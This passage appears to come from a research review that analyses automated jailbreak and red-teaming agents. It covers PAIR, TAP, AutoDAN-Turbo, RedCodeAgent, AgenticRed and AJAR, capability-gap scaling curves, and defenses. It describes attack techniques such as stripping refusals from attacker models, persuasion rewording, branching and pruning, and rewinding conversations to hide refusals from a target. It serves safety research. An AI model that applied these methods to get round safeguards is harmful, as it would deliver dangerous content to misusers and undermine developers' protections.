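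Six of the ten models complied with at least 96% of requests, so weak safeguards remained common in late 2025. However, Young's attacker had more help than Hagendorff's, because it ran inside a program that explored up to six lines of conversation at once, scored the replies and dropped the unpromising branches. DeepSeek V3.1 was both the attacker and the main judge, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with a second judge's (kappa of 0.54).

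Safeguards on some models have meanwhile improved. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies credits the improvement to developers' engineering work on safeguards. If attackers improve, old models that stay the same become easier to jailbreak, but new models need not be easier targets.

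### How much skill an attacker still needs

The researchers in Hagendorff's experiment wrote the attackers' instructions themselves and refined them through "extensive pretesting"; no non-experts took part. The instructions listed persuasive approaches and gave advice on handling refusals. When the researchers later classified the attackers' messages, they found that the approaches came largely from this list, with "little additional creativity". They had criticized an earlier attack agent for relying on strategies that people had chosen in advance, but their own agents mostly did the same.

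Still, someone only has to write good instructions once. Anyone with a copy can insert a new request and start a conversation, which takes no technical skill. A universal jailbreak is just as easy to reuse, but its wording is fixed, so a developer can train a model to recognise it. An agent words its messages differently each time, which could keep the instructions working for longer. The study did not test this, because it targeted only one set of models, which developers have since replaced.

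An attacker also needs to know whether an answer works. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some answers by hand but could not rule out that others were made up, and they could not safely run some of the harmful code that the targets had written. A novice would have more trouble than they did telling a working procedure from one that only sounds plausible.

How much skill the agent saves also depends on how much people needed before. The weaker safeguards of a few years ago were easier to get past than *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* suggests when it says that jailbreaking traditionally took complex methods or expert knowledge. In an experiment described in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people, half of them self-rated novices, tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The self-rated experts did better, and some novices failed completely, but other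 novices succeeded with approaches they had thought up themselves.

Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their attempts. This made no statistically significant difference, although with 46 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. One participant relayed messages between ChatGPT and the target so that ChatGPT could revise each attempt based on the target's last reply. Hagendorff's agents do essentially the same thing without a person relaying the messages.

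Expertise still helps against newer models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared jailbreaks that experts assembled with jailbreaks that a program assembled at random from the same components. The experts' versions had a higher average success rate on every model, though largely against the same weak points.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on the subject of the request. Davies reports that AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. None of Hagendorff's seven categories covers biological weapons, and at least one request is for instructions on lock-picking, which people teach openly as a hobby. The experiment's results therefore apply mainly to the topics that developers defend least. They are good evidence that a person with a copied set of instructions could succeed on those topics against the weaker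 targets. The results for Claude 4 Sonnet give no reason to think the same is true of well-defended models.

### One operator and 674 attacks

Besides the skilled work of writing the instructions, professional red-teamers spend time choosing among published attacks, writing code to run them and sorting the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent built to take over this work. The operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent selects from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of rewriting a request, writes a program to run the attack, and reports what it found.

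The researchers tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. They set 68 goals, and in about three hours the agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, without anyone writing code. The paper reports an 85% attack success rate and concludes that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours.

The 85% success rate overstates how often the attacks worked. It comes from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) ended in a full jailbreak. Another 20 ended in partial compliance and 253 in refusal. Full and partial successes total 421, which leaves 152 findings unexplained. The paper also lists 152 low-severity findings, so it appears to count 152 refusals as successes. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them.

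Llama Scout was also an easy target. The paper reports that attacks that did not rewrite the request still succeeded 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* cautions that results on a mid-sized open model reveal little about current frontier systems.

The time saving is plausible, but Dheekonda and colleagues did not time people doing the same assessment by hand, and they acknowledge that a full assessment with the agent would take days. They also have a commercial interest in the comparison because they work for Dreadnode, a security company, and the agent requires its platform. The researchers ran the case study themselves, and Dheekonda had helped create two earlier red-teaming tools at Microsoft. The operator did not have to write code, but already had the experience to know what to ask for and how to read the results.

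Earlier evidence from the same company has a similar weakness. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Dreadnode's practice site. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. But users chose whether to automate, and those able to write a script may have been better attackers anyway. The researchers also classed any session with over 1,000 requests as automated, which mixes automation with persistence. On some challenges, people who succeeded by hand were faster.

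An attacker using an agent needs a model that won't refuse the task. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running the agent sometimes refused to build an attack because it judged the goal harmful, so the team chose a Moonshot model as attacker and judge. He also said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at new combinations of exploits, and against systems that few people have attacked before. A newly deployed safeguard is one such system.

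## Attacker and target capability across more than 500 pairs of models

Hagendorff's experiment could not show how success depends on the ability of the attacker or the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs across many model families and sizes, looking for a rule that predicts how often one model will jailbreak another.

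The study of 600 pairs of models raises a concern about what it calls a "weak-to-strong problem". Red teaming has mostly meant capable people attacking less capable models. Once models overtake their testers, a failed attack may only show that the tester was too weak, and a stronger attacker might still succeed.

### How the pairs were tested

The attacks imitate a human red-teamer who works through conversation. In PAIR, the attacker model reads the target's last refusal and rewrites its request. In Crescendo, it spreads the attempt over several turns. Neither method uses gradients or has the attacker write a search program, so the results concern attackers that talk a target into helping.

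A model with its safety training intact is an unreliable attacker because it may refuse to continue. DeepSeek-R1, for example, stopped on ethical grounds. Panfilov and colleagues removed this training from their open attacker models by fine-tuning them, or training them a little further on new examples, until they stopped refusing. Otherwise the experiment would have measured the models' willingness to attack as well as their ability.

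An attacker model's willingness to attack can matter more than its ability. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025) ran over 6,000 exchanges between models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. The harm in the target's replies rose with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's, with a correlation of 0.51, so relative size accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Harm fell as the attacker's own refusals rose, with a correlation of −0.93. The second correlation is partly built in, since an attacker that refuses is not attacking, but it still means that a commercial model rented as an attacker may be much less effective than its benchmark scores suggest.

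The harmful requests in Panfilov's experiment came from HarmBench, a public test set, and an automated judge decided which replies counted as successes. The requests and methods were the same for every pair, so the pairs can be compared with one another. A success rate from a different experiment cannot simply be placed on Panfilov's curve, for the reasons that Chouldechova and colleagues give.

### The capability gap

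Panfilov and colleagues measure general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers 14 subject areas, from mathematics to law. They do not subtract one score from the other directly. They first convert each score *s*, written as a fraction, into a logit:

logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds of a correct answer. A model that scores 75% has odds of 3, and one that scores 60% has odds of 1.5. The capability gap is then

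gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The capability gap is positive when the attacker is the stronger model, zero when the two models are equal, and negative when the target is stronger. The conversion stretches the scale near the top, where going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes.

For a fixed target, the predicted attack success rate is a straight line in the same units:

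logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*.

The slope *k* determines how much an attacker gains from being more capable. The constant *b* determines how often an attacker of equal ability succeeds, so it reflects how well the developer has defended that particular target. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds of success = e^*b* × (attacker's odds / target's odds)^*k*.

A target that scores 60% has odds of 1.5. An attacker that scores 40% has odds of 0.67, less than half the target's, and one that scores 75% has odds of 3, twice the target's. The values of *k* and *b* below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not Panfilov's estimates.

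| Assumed target | Attacker scoring 40% | Attacker scoring 60% | Attacker scoring 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success at equal ability, *k* = 2 | 16% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% success at equal ability, *k* = 1 | 31% | 50% | 67% |
| 2% success at equal ability, *k* = 2 | 0.4% | 2% | 7.5% |

In the first row, the stronger attacker's odds of success are 2² = 4, which is a success rate of 80%. The second row shows the effect of an error in the slope. If the true slope were 1 and a forecaster used 2, they would predict about half the real success rate for the weaker attacker. In the third row, the target is equally capable but better defended, and even the stronger attacker usually fails.

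Two of the paper's three main findings describe this curve. More capable models are better attackers, and success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. The curve is a smooth S-shape, with no sudden drop where the two are equally capable. It is steepest where the success rate is 50%, which is the point of equal capability only if equally matched attackers succeed about half the time, as in the table's first two rows.

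### A fixed safeguard and better attackers

If a developer leaves the 60% target unchanged while attackers improve, an attacker that scores 90% will have six times the target's odds. With *k* = 2, the odds of a successful attack are then 6², or 36, times what they are at equal ability. Success rises from 50% to 97% on the weakly defended target and from 2% to 42% on the well-defended one. This is the mechanism behind Hagendorff's "alignment regression", and Panfilov's experiment is much better evidence for it because it compares many attackers of different strength on the same targets.

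The 42% depends heavily on the assumed slope. With *k* = 1, it would be 11%. It also depends on whether a line fitted to today's attackers holds for better ones.

Developers can change *b* for a model they host by retraining it or adding a classifier when attackers improve, but they cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that other people already run. The curve is therefore most worrying for old models that nobody maintains, such as an open model built into a product that is no longer updated. An attacker who has the weights also has an easier option than a jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models, and Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from their own attacker models.

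### Weak attackers and strong targets

The same curve predicts that an attacker who does not improve will do worse against each new generation of targets. If an attacker that scores 60% succeeds half the time against an equal, it will succeed only 2.7% of the time against a target that scores 90%, again with *k* = 2. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that human red-teamers may become ineffective against future models, because people's abilities do not rise with each model release.

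It is doubtful that the curve applies to human attackers, because it is based on attacks by language models imitating people. An exam score is also a poor measure of a red team's capability, since the team may have weeks to work, colleagues to consult and strong models to use.

Competitions provide more direct evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. The injections had to make the model do something harmful, usually without revealing it to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models, as measured by GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation (−0.31, p = 0.3) could easily be due to chance.

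This is weak evidence against the curve. With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.55 to be statistically significant, so the competition could have missed a moderate effect. Nearly all the models were strong, which makes any effect of ability harder to see. Still, the curve predicts a clear decline for a fixed group of attackers, and ability explained only about a tenth of the variation.

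AISI's similar figure of about 10% comes from an earlier competition, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes in full. In that competition, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in how well they resisted attack. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly more robust.

Differences between developers seem to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, success rates followed the order the curve predicts, at 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. A plausible explanation is that models in one family receive similar safety training, so *b* stays roughly constant and the effect of ability becomes visible, but three models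 are too few to establish this.

Model size within a family is no more reliable a predictor of robustness. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds conflicting results. HarmBench's developers saw no link between size and robustness within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another study found that Greedy Coordinate Gradient's success rate rose with size in one group of models, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. In a third study, direct requests worked about four times as often on a 1.6-billion-parameter model as on a 12-billion one from the same family.

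None of this suggests that human attackers have become ineffective. In Dziemian's competition, successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, even against the most robust models. As of December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

A red team should work differently against stronger targets, because it will learn little about them by reusing attacks developed on weaker models. The 44 attacks in Dziemian's test set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker targets, never worked on Opus 4.5.

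### An automated test from 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tests weak attackers against strong targets more directly. It revises the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 mentioned earlier, adding a third target and a stricter panel, in which at least four of five judge models must agree that a reply is harmful. The attackers were open models of 27 and 32 billion parameters with their refusals removed. Each target faced 7,826 harmful requests under each of two methods. In the first, a tree search, the attacker develops several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. In the second, it sends a single persuasive version of the request.

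| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search, requests that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, requests that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

These low rates fit the idea that weak attackers do badly against strong targets. However, Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to break. A better attacker may explain some of the difference, because Franco used the older attacker on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and the newer one on Fable 5.1. Franco doubts that this explains everything, since success on child-safety requests under tree search fell by nearly half from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the change of attacker mattered.

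Even if attacks succeed less often against more capable models, the harm that attackers can do need not fall. A low success rate can still produce many harmful answers. Across the two methods, the attackers got 1,282 confirmed harmful replies from Fable 5.1, about one for every twelve requests, without a human expert. Each successful attack on a strong model may also be more useful to the attacker. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but that of Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, by only 7.7%.

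### Social science and persuasion

Panfilov's third main finding is that an attacker model's success correlated with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro. The paper takes this as a sign that persuasion matters and recommends that developers measure and control how well their models can persuade and manipulate people.

The correlation alone is weak evidence for that. A model that does well in psychology usually does well in physics too, because larger and better-trained models improve in every subject. One group of subjects will correlate best with attack success even if none of them has a special role. And the exam tests what a model knows about people, not whether it can persuade them.

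Other experiments show that persuasive wording does make attacks more successful. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) compared harmful requests with versions rewritten according to established principles of persuasion. The rewritten requests succeeded more often on all six target models, reaching success rates of 28% on Llama 2 and 72% on Vicuna. Because the wording changed while the targets stayed the same, this is evidence that the wording caused the increase. It does not show that attackers with better social-science scores write more persuasive requests.

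Franco's results suggest that resistance to persuasion varies a lot between targets. Among requests that got a reply, persuasion worked nearly fourteen times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while tree search worked only about 1.2 times as often. A capability gap doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a stronger attacker should have done better with both methods. The cause seems more likely to be a change in how Fable 5.1 responds to a plausible excuse.

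To test Panfilov's explanation properly, researchers could train one attacker to be more persuasive, check that its other abilities had not changed, and run both versions on the same targets. Even if the more persuasive version succeeded more often, the result would apply mainly to attacks by conversation, because an agent that writes search programs may depend more on its ability to code.

### Classifiers, long searches and trained attackers

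The curve describes the target by its own exam score and has no term for a classifier. Any effect of a classifier has to appear in *k* or *b*, and an estimate made without a classifier is a poor guide to how the same model would perform behind one. A classifier may also reverse the expected effect of the target's ability. AISI points out that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it understands messages that the weaker model monitoring it does not. In that case, the gap between the target and its monitor matters as well as the gap between the attacker and the target.

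The curve does not apply to AISI's boundary-point attack. No language model planned the attempts, so there was no attacker's exam score to enter in the formula.

Attack success also depends on the attack budget. *GPT-Red* (2026) tested a model without further attack training against a target from the GPT-5 series. Success rose as the attacker made more queries, both when it made separate attempts and when it worked as an agent, revising one attack over time. The capability gap was constant because the two models stayed the same. Any fitted *k* and *b* therefore apply only to the attack budget used to fit them, and a forecast for an agent that works for days would need its own measurements.

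By contrast, more than half of the successes of Franco's tree search against the two Fable models came on the first step, and later steps added progressively less. But the search stopped after three steps, too few to show what a longer search would find. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth found that success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power, even against models trained to resist attacks. Attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did on every model tested, though the trends do not rule out that defenders would eventually gain the advantage with larger models trained this way.

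Specialised training can make an attacker better than its general ability would suggest. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The trained versions attacked more effectively than the original, including on goals absent from training. The training rewarded successful attacks rather than exam answers, so MMLU-Pro scores could easily fail to reflect the improvement.

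MMLU-Pro has also become less useful for comparing the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues list it among the benchmarks on which frontier models now score above 90%. Near the top, small errors in the score produce large errors in the capability gap. With *k* = 2 and even odds at equal ability, an attacker that scores 52% against a target at 50% has a predicted success rate of 54%. For an attacker at 92% and a target at 90%, the same two-point lead gives 62%. A few badly written exam questions could account for a two-point difference.

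## What planning, feedback and memory each add

Panfilov's curve describes an attacker by a single exam score. That score does not capture how an attack agent chooses what to try next, the feedback it gets on each attempt, or the memory it often keeps of earlier ones. Researchers measure what each of these parts contributes by ablation, which means removing the part and running the agent again. The result is easy to interpret only if the base model, the number of queries and the judge stay the same, and few studies of attack agents hold all three fixed.

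### Feedback, branching and pruning

PAIR, one of the two methods in Panfilov's experiment, revises a single line of attack after each reply, guided by an evaluator's score. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tree of Attacks*, adds branching and pruning. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of its surviving attempts, and the evaluator discards those that look unpromising before the target sees them.

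On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7 queries. PAIR ran as its designers recommend, with several independent attempts sharing one budget. TAP sent fewer queries, so extra queries cannot explain its higher success rate.

Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each step in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12% of the full version's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries to the target. The drawback of pruning is that it replaces those queries with calls to the evaluator. An attacker worried about losing accounts would still benefit, provided the evaluator runs where the target's developer cannot see it.

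### A library of lessons

PAIR and TAP start from nothing with each new request. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker a library that it builds as it works. When one attempt scores higher than another, a summariser model describes what changed, and the program files this description under the target's reply to the weaker attempt. If a target later gives a similar reply, the program retrieves the description and passes it to the attacker.

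Across eight target models, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 57.7% success with Llama 3 70B as the attacker, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. Liu and colleagues gave all the methods the same total number of iterations, so extra iterations do not explain the lead. But the systems differ in more than their memory, and AutoDAN-Turbo had already run on the same 400 requests for five rounds before the final test. Those earlier rounds probably made little difference, since success fell by less than four points on requests from other datasets.

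With the finished library, a successful attack took 6.7 queries on average, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP. Those figures exclude the queries used to build the library. The five practice rounds allowed up to 150 attempts per request, or 300,000 in all, though many requests would have stopped early. If building the library took all 300,000, an attacker saving 46 queries per success would need about 6,500 successes to offset them. That is too many for most individual attackers, but anyone can copy an existing library.

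One of the paper's experiments helps separate the library's effect from that of the model using it. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B and gave it, unchanged, to other attacker models. Against Llama 3 70B, the success rate was 41.3% when Llama 2 7B attacked and 58.8% when Llama 3 70B did. Letting the attackers keep adding to the library never raised success by more than five percentage points. So once an attacker has a reasonable stock of strategies, a better model seems to help more than additional strategies. Llama 2 7B may also have been more likely to refuse to attack, in which case the gap in success would overstate the difference in ability.

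### Plain requests and fixed lists

An agent can also choose among existing attack programs instead of inventing its own approach. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, built on GPT-4o mini to attack coding agents, which write and run software for a user. The attacker has five tools, four of them published jailbreak programs, and a memory of past successes from which it retrieves the three most relevant. The main test had 810 cases, such as deleting a protected file. Scripts checked whether the harmful action had happened in an isolated environment, which is more reliable than asking a model to judge the reply.

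The table below shows the results against OpenCodeInterpreter, an open coding agent. The last column covers the remaining cases, where the target did not refuse but the harmful action did not happen.

| Attack | Succeeded | Refused | Failed without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 55.5% | 14.7% | 29.8% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 54.7% | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| AmpleGCG | 41.1% | 32.6% | 26.3% |
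| AdvPrompter | 46.4% | 14.6% | 39.0% |
| AutoDAN | 29.3% | 27.7% | 43.1% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

None of the four jailbreak programs beat the plain request. Microsoft Research's summary of the work, *RedCodeAgent*, explains that getting past a refusal is not enough, because the target must also write and run code that does what the attacker wants. A request can lose details of the task when an optimiser alters it. Refusals were also uncommon here, which left little room for improvement. Optimised jailbreaks still help when refusal is the main obstacle. On a separate set of 160 malware requests, where the same target refused 90% of plain requests, Greedy Coordinate Gradient raised success from 9.4% to 35.6%.

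The agent beat the plain request by 17 points, but most of that gain does not require an agent. Guo and colleagues also measured how often the plain request or any of the four programs worked. At least one of these five methods succeeded on 68.6% of cases, only four points below the agent. Trying them in turn until one worked took 150 seconds per case on average, compared with 121 for the agent. The agent also had a code-rewriting tool that the fixed list lacked, so even the four-point gap may not come from better planning.

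The paper also has one of the cleaner tests of memory, since the base model, the tools and the shuffled order of cases all stayed the same. Removing the memory lowered success from 70.3% to 61.2% on one target and from 77.8% to 68.0% on another. Without its memory, the agent did worse than the fixed list, which suggests that it was poor at choosing tools until it had examples to copy. A bandit algorithm might have learned the same thing, but Guo and colleagues did not try one. Starting with 36 past successes in memory did not improve results (70.9%, compared with 72.5% from an empty memory), so the agent seems to need only a few examples, which it soon finds for itself.

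Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the base model raised success by less than two points. With Llama 3.3 70B, success was much lower, at 58.0%. This seems to be mainly because 36% of Llama's tool calls had the wrong format. Qwen3 235B had similar trouble following instructions in Hagendorff's experiment.

### Letting a model design the attack system

In all these systems, people decided how the parts fit together. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPT-5 to write complete attack systems as programs. Each program directs a weaker attacker model, which drafts the attack text, and the program can query the target and the judge while it runs.

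AgenticRed's search imitates evolution. It starts with an archive of two human-designed systems and their success rates. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes three new systems. AgenticRed tests each of them on 16 harmful requests, then tests the best one on 50 requests and adds it to the archive with its score. The systems also share a record of prompts that failed or succeeded, so later generations can avoid repeating failures. After ten generations, GPT-5 has written 30 systems.

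Sixteen requests are too few to measure a system's success rate precisely. If the true rate is 50%, the score on 16 requests has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the best of three systems may have scored highest by luck. The test on 50 requests partly corrects for this, and Yuan and colleagues also checked the resulting systems on requests they had kept out of the search.

The best evolved systems succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama 2 7B, 98% to Llama 3 8B and 100% to Qwen3 8B. Adversarial Reasoning, the strongest hand-designed system overall, reached 60%, 88% and 80%. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 36%, 62% and 83%.

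The same automated judge guided the search and scored the results, and the systems stopped as soon as it reported a success. Both features favour attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Yuan and colleagues therefore asked five people to check 200 replies. A majority of the checkers rejected about 13 of the 151 replies that the judge had counted as successes. The true rates are probably several points lower than the reported ones, but errors of this size cannot explain the 36-point lead on Llama 2.

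The evolved systems also worked on closed models that were not used to evolve them. The system evolved against Llama 2 succeeded on every request to GPT-5.1, 88% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 48% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. The search method transferred to these models, but each new request still required a new search. The system needed 94 queries per success on GPT-5.1, 221 on GPT-5.2 and 736 on Haiku 4.5. A second system, evolved against Qwen3 8B, succeeded on 44% of requests to Haiku 4.5 and needed only 53 queries per success, about one-fourteenth as many as the first system.

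X-Teaming, a hand-designed attack in which several models plan and revise a conversation, did nearly as well as the evolved system on most of these targets. It scored 95.5% on GPT-5.1, 75.5% on GPT-5.2 and 47.5% on Haiku 4.5, and it beat the evolved system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 68% to 60%. Yuan and colleagues took these figures from another paper, so the query budgets may differ. The results on closed models are therefore weak evidence that a model designs better attack systems than people do.

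The ablations, all with Llama 2 7B as the target, show how much the search owed to what it started with:

- When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two human designs from the archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. That design already succeeded about half the time.
- With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 as the designer, the new systems were only slightly better than the ones in the archive.
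- With a weaker model drafting the attack text, success fell, but the evolved system still beat Adversarial Reasoning and AutoDAN-Turbo.
- With one new system per generation and so no selection, the best score was 6% lower, or about three of the 50 requests.

The last of these runs tried only a third as many designs as the full search, so comparing the two does not show how much of any difference came from selection and how much from more attempts. A fair test would have run the search without selection for 30 generations.

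The evidence on feedback has a similar flaw. In an early trial, the systems could not query the target or the judge, and none of the new designs succeeded on more than 2% of requests. Yuan and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the missing feedback. But GPT-3.5 designed those systems and GPT-5 designed the later ones, so the change of model could also explain the difference. Queries per success fell in later generations. The researchers credit the shared record of prompts, but they did not run the search without that record.

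A full search took five days and cost between $500 and $1,000, nearly all of it for rented processors. The calls to GPT-5 cost about $10, which is very little for design work that would take a researcher much longer, although the search needed a good human design to start from. GPT-5 also kept reusing the same few published techniques, some of which appeared in every generation. The search was good at combining known techniques, but there is less evidence that it found anything new.

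### Rewinding a conversation

When the target refuses during a long conversation, the refusal stays in the conversation and may make further refusals more likely. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) describes an agent that can rewind to a point before the refusal and continue from there. The agent runs on DeepSeek V3.2 and carries out published conversational attacks. Its target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each of 200 requests, the agent had up to seven turns, with up to three retries per turn.

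X-Teaming succeeded on 76% of requests when the agent ran it, compared with 65% in its original form. The agent-run version succeeded on 47 requests where the original failed, and failed on 25 where the original succeeded. Dou and Yang report p < 0.001 for the difference, but a standard paired test on those counts gives about 0.01.

The agent had rewound the conversation at least once in 36 of its 47 extra successes. This suggests that rewinding helped, but the agent rewinds when it meets resistance, so rewinds would be common in difficult conversations either way. Dou and Yang did not run the agent with rewinding switched off. They also do not name the model that ran the original version of X-Teaming, so a better attacker model could account for part of the gain.

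Outside attackers can often rewind a conversation too. A program that uses a model through its developer's API usually sends the whole conversation with each message, so it can leave out the refusal. The model then can't see the failed attempt, but the developer's logs still record it, which is another reason to monitor accounts as well as single conversations.

### Targets that use tools

Dou and Yang then gave the target simulated tools, as if it were working as an agent. They attacked it with X-Teaming; Crescendo, which escalates gradually; and ActorAttack, which plans a set of roles at the start.

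| Attack | Success without tools | Success with tools | Requests gained | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51% | 56% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91% | 78% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the slow build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, and fill the conversation with technical output. ActorAttack does most of its planning early, and tools may make its invented situation seem more concrete. The experiment did not test either explanation. A small model may also handle tools badly and lose track of the conversation. If so, the drop would be smaller with a larger target.

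The rise for ActorAttack may be due to chance. If tools made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 32 would occur about 30% of the time. The two falls are far too large to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tools can make a conversational attack less effective, but weak evidence that they can make one more effective. Tools changed the outcome for 48 to 87 of the 200 requests, depending on the attack, so testing a model as a chatbot is a poor way to predict which requests will succeed once it has tools.

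### Remembering why an attack works

AutoDAN-Turbo and RedCodeAgent both store what worked. If a stored attack later fails, the attacker cannot tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the attack is poorly suited to the new case. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores explanations instead. Each entry records why an attack works, what condition it needs, and what evidence would disprove the explanation. For example, the explanation might be that a coding agent performs privileged actions without checking who authorised them. Observing the agent make that check would disprove it.

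The system writes down its explanation before it designs the attack, so it cannot invent a reason afterwards. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, one or more of them in a successful attack, and only if

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations in four tests give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, which is not.

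The targets were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running on models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own. After a discovery phase, every method got one attempt at each new test case, with no feedback. The stored explanations led to success on 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for AutoRISE, the best rival search method. They also took fewer queries to discover than any rival's results. This design controls for the number of queries better than most designs do. But replaying the attacks published with the three benchmarks averaged 37.0% across the same settings, which is higher than every rival search method and reduces the stored explanations' lead to ten points.

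The base models also differed. The new system did its research with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most rivals wrote their attacks with Qwen 3.7 Max. Mao and colleagues therefore ran their system again with Qwen 3.7 Max, against Claude Code running on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Benchmark | Best of four rivals, with Qwen | Stored explanations, with Qwen | Stored explanations, with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
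| AgentHazard | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% |
| AgentDyn | 23.2% | 33.9% | 37.5% |
| DTap | 52.0% | 53.1% | 59.2% |

The system led by an average of 12 points in these three comparisons with Opus 4.8 but by four points with the same model as its rivals, so about two-thirds of its advantage came from the stronger base model. The remaining lead comes almost entirely from AgentDyn, where it amounts to six of 56 cases. AutoRISE is missing from this comparison because its research does not run on Qwen, so the base model's share of the lead over AutoRISE is unknown.

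The ablations kept the base model fixed. Removing the requirement to state what would refute an explanation lowered average success by 13 points, to about the level of AutoRISE. Removing the critic model, which reviews the stored explanations every ten rounds, lowered it by about six points. In one setting, the critic made almost no difference to success during discovery but changed success on new cases by 18 points, so an agent's success during discovery can be a poor measure of what it has learned.

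Removing what Mao and colleagues call memory reduced performance by only four points. That version still stored explanations, but accepted each one after a single success instead of waiting for repeated confirmation. The four-point drop therefore measures the value of checking an explanation before keeping it, and is not comparable to the nine or ten points that RedCodeAgent lost when it had no memory at all.

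Stored explanations also help defenders, because each one describes a condition that a developer can remove. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each family of weaknesses, such as a check on authorisation before a privileged action. Together, the patches lowered attack success on AgentHazard by 41 points, to 37% on Claude Code and 33% on Codex. These rates were about 14 points lower than with a general-purpose safety classifier. But the attacks did not adapt to the patches, so the patches still need the kind of adaptive test that Nasr and colleagues ran.

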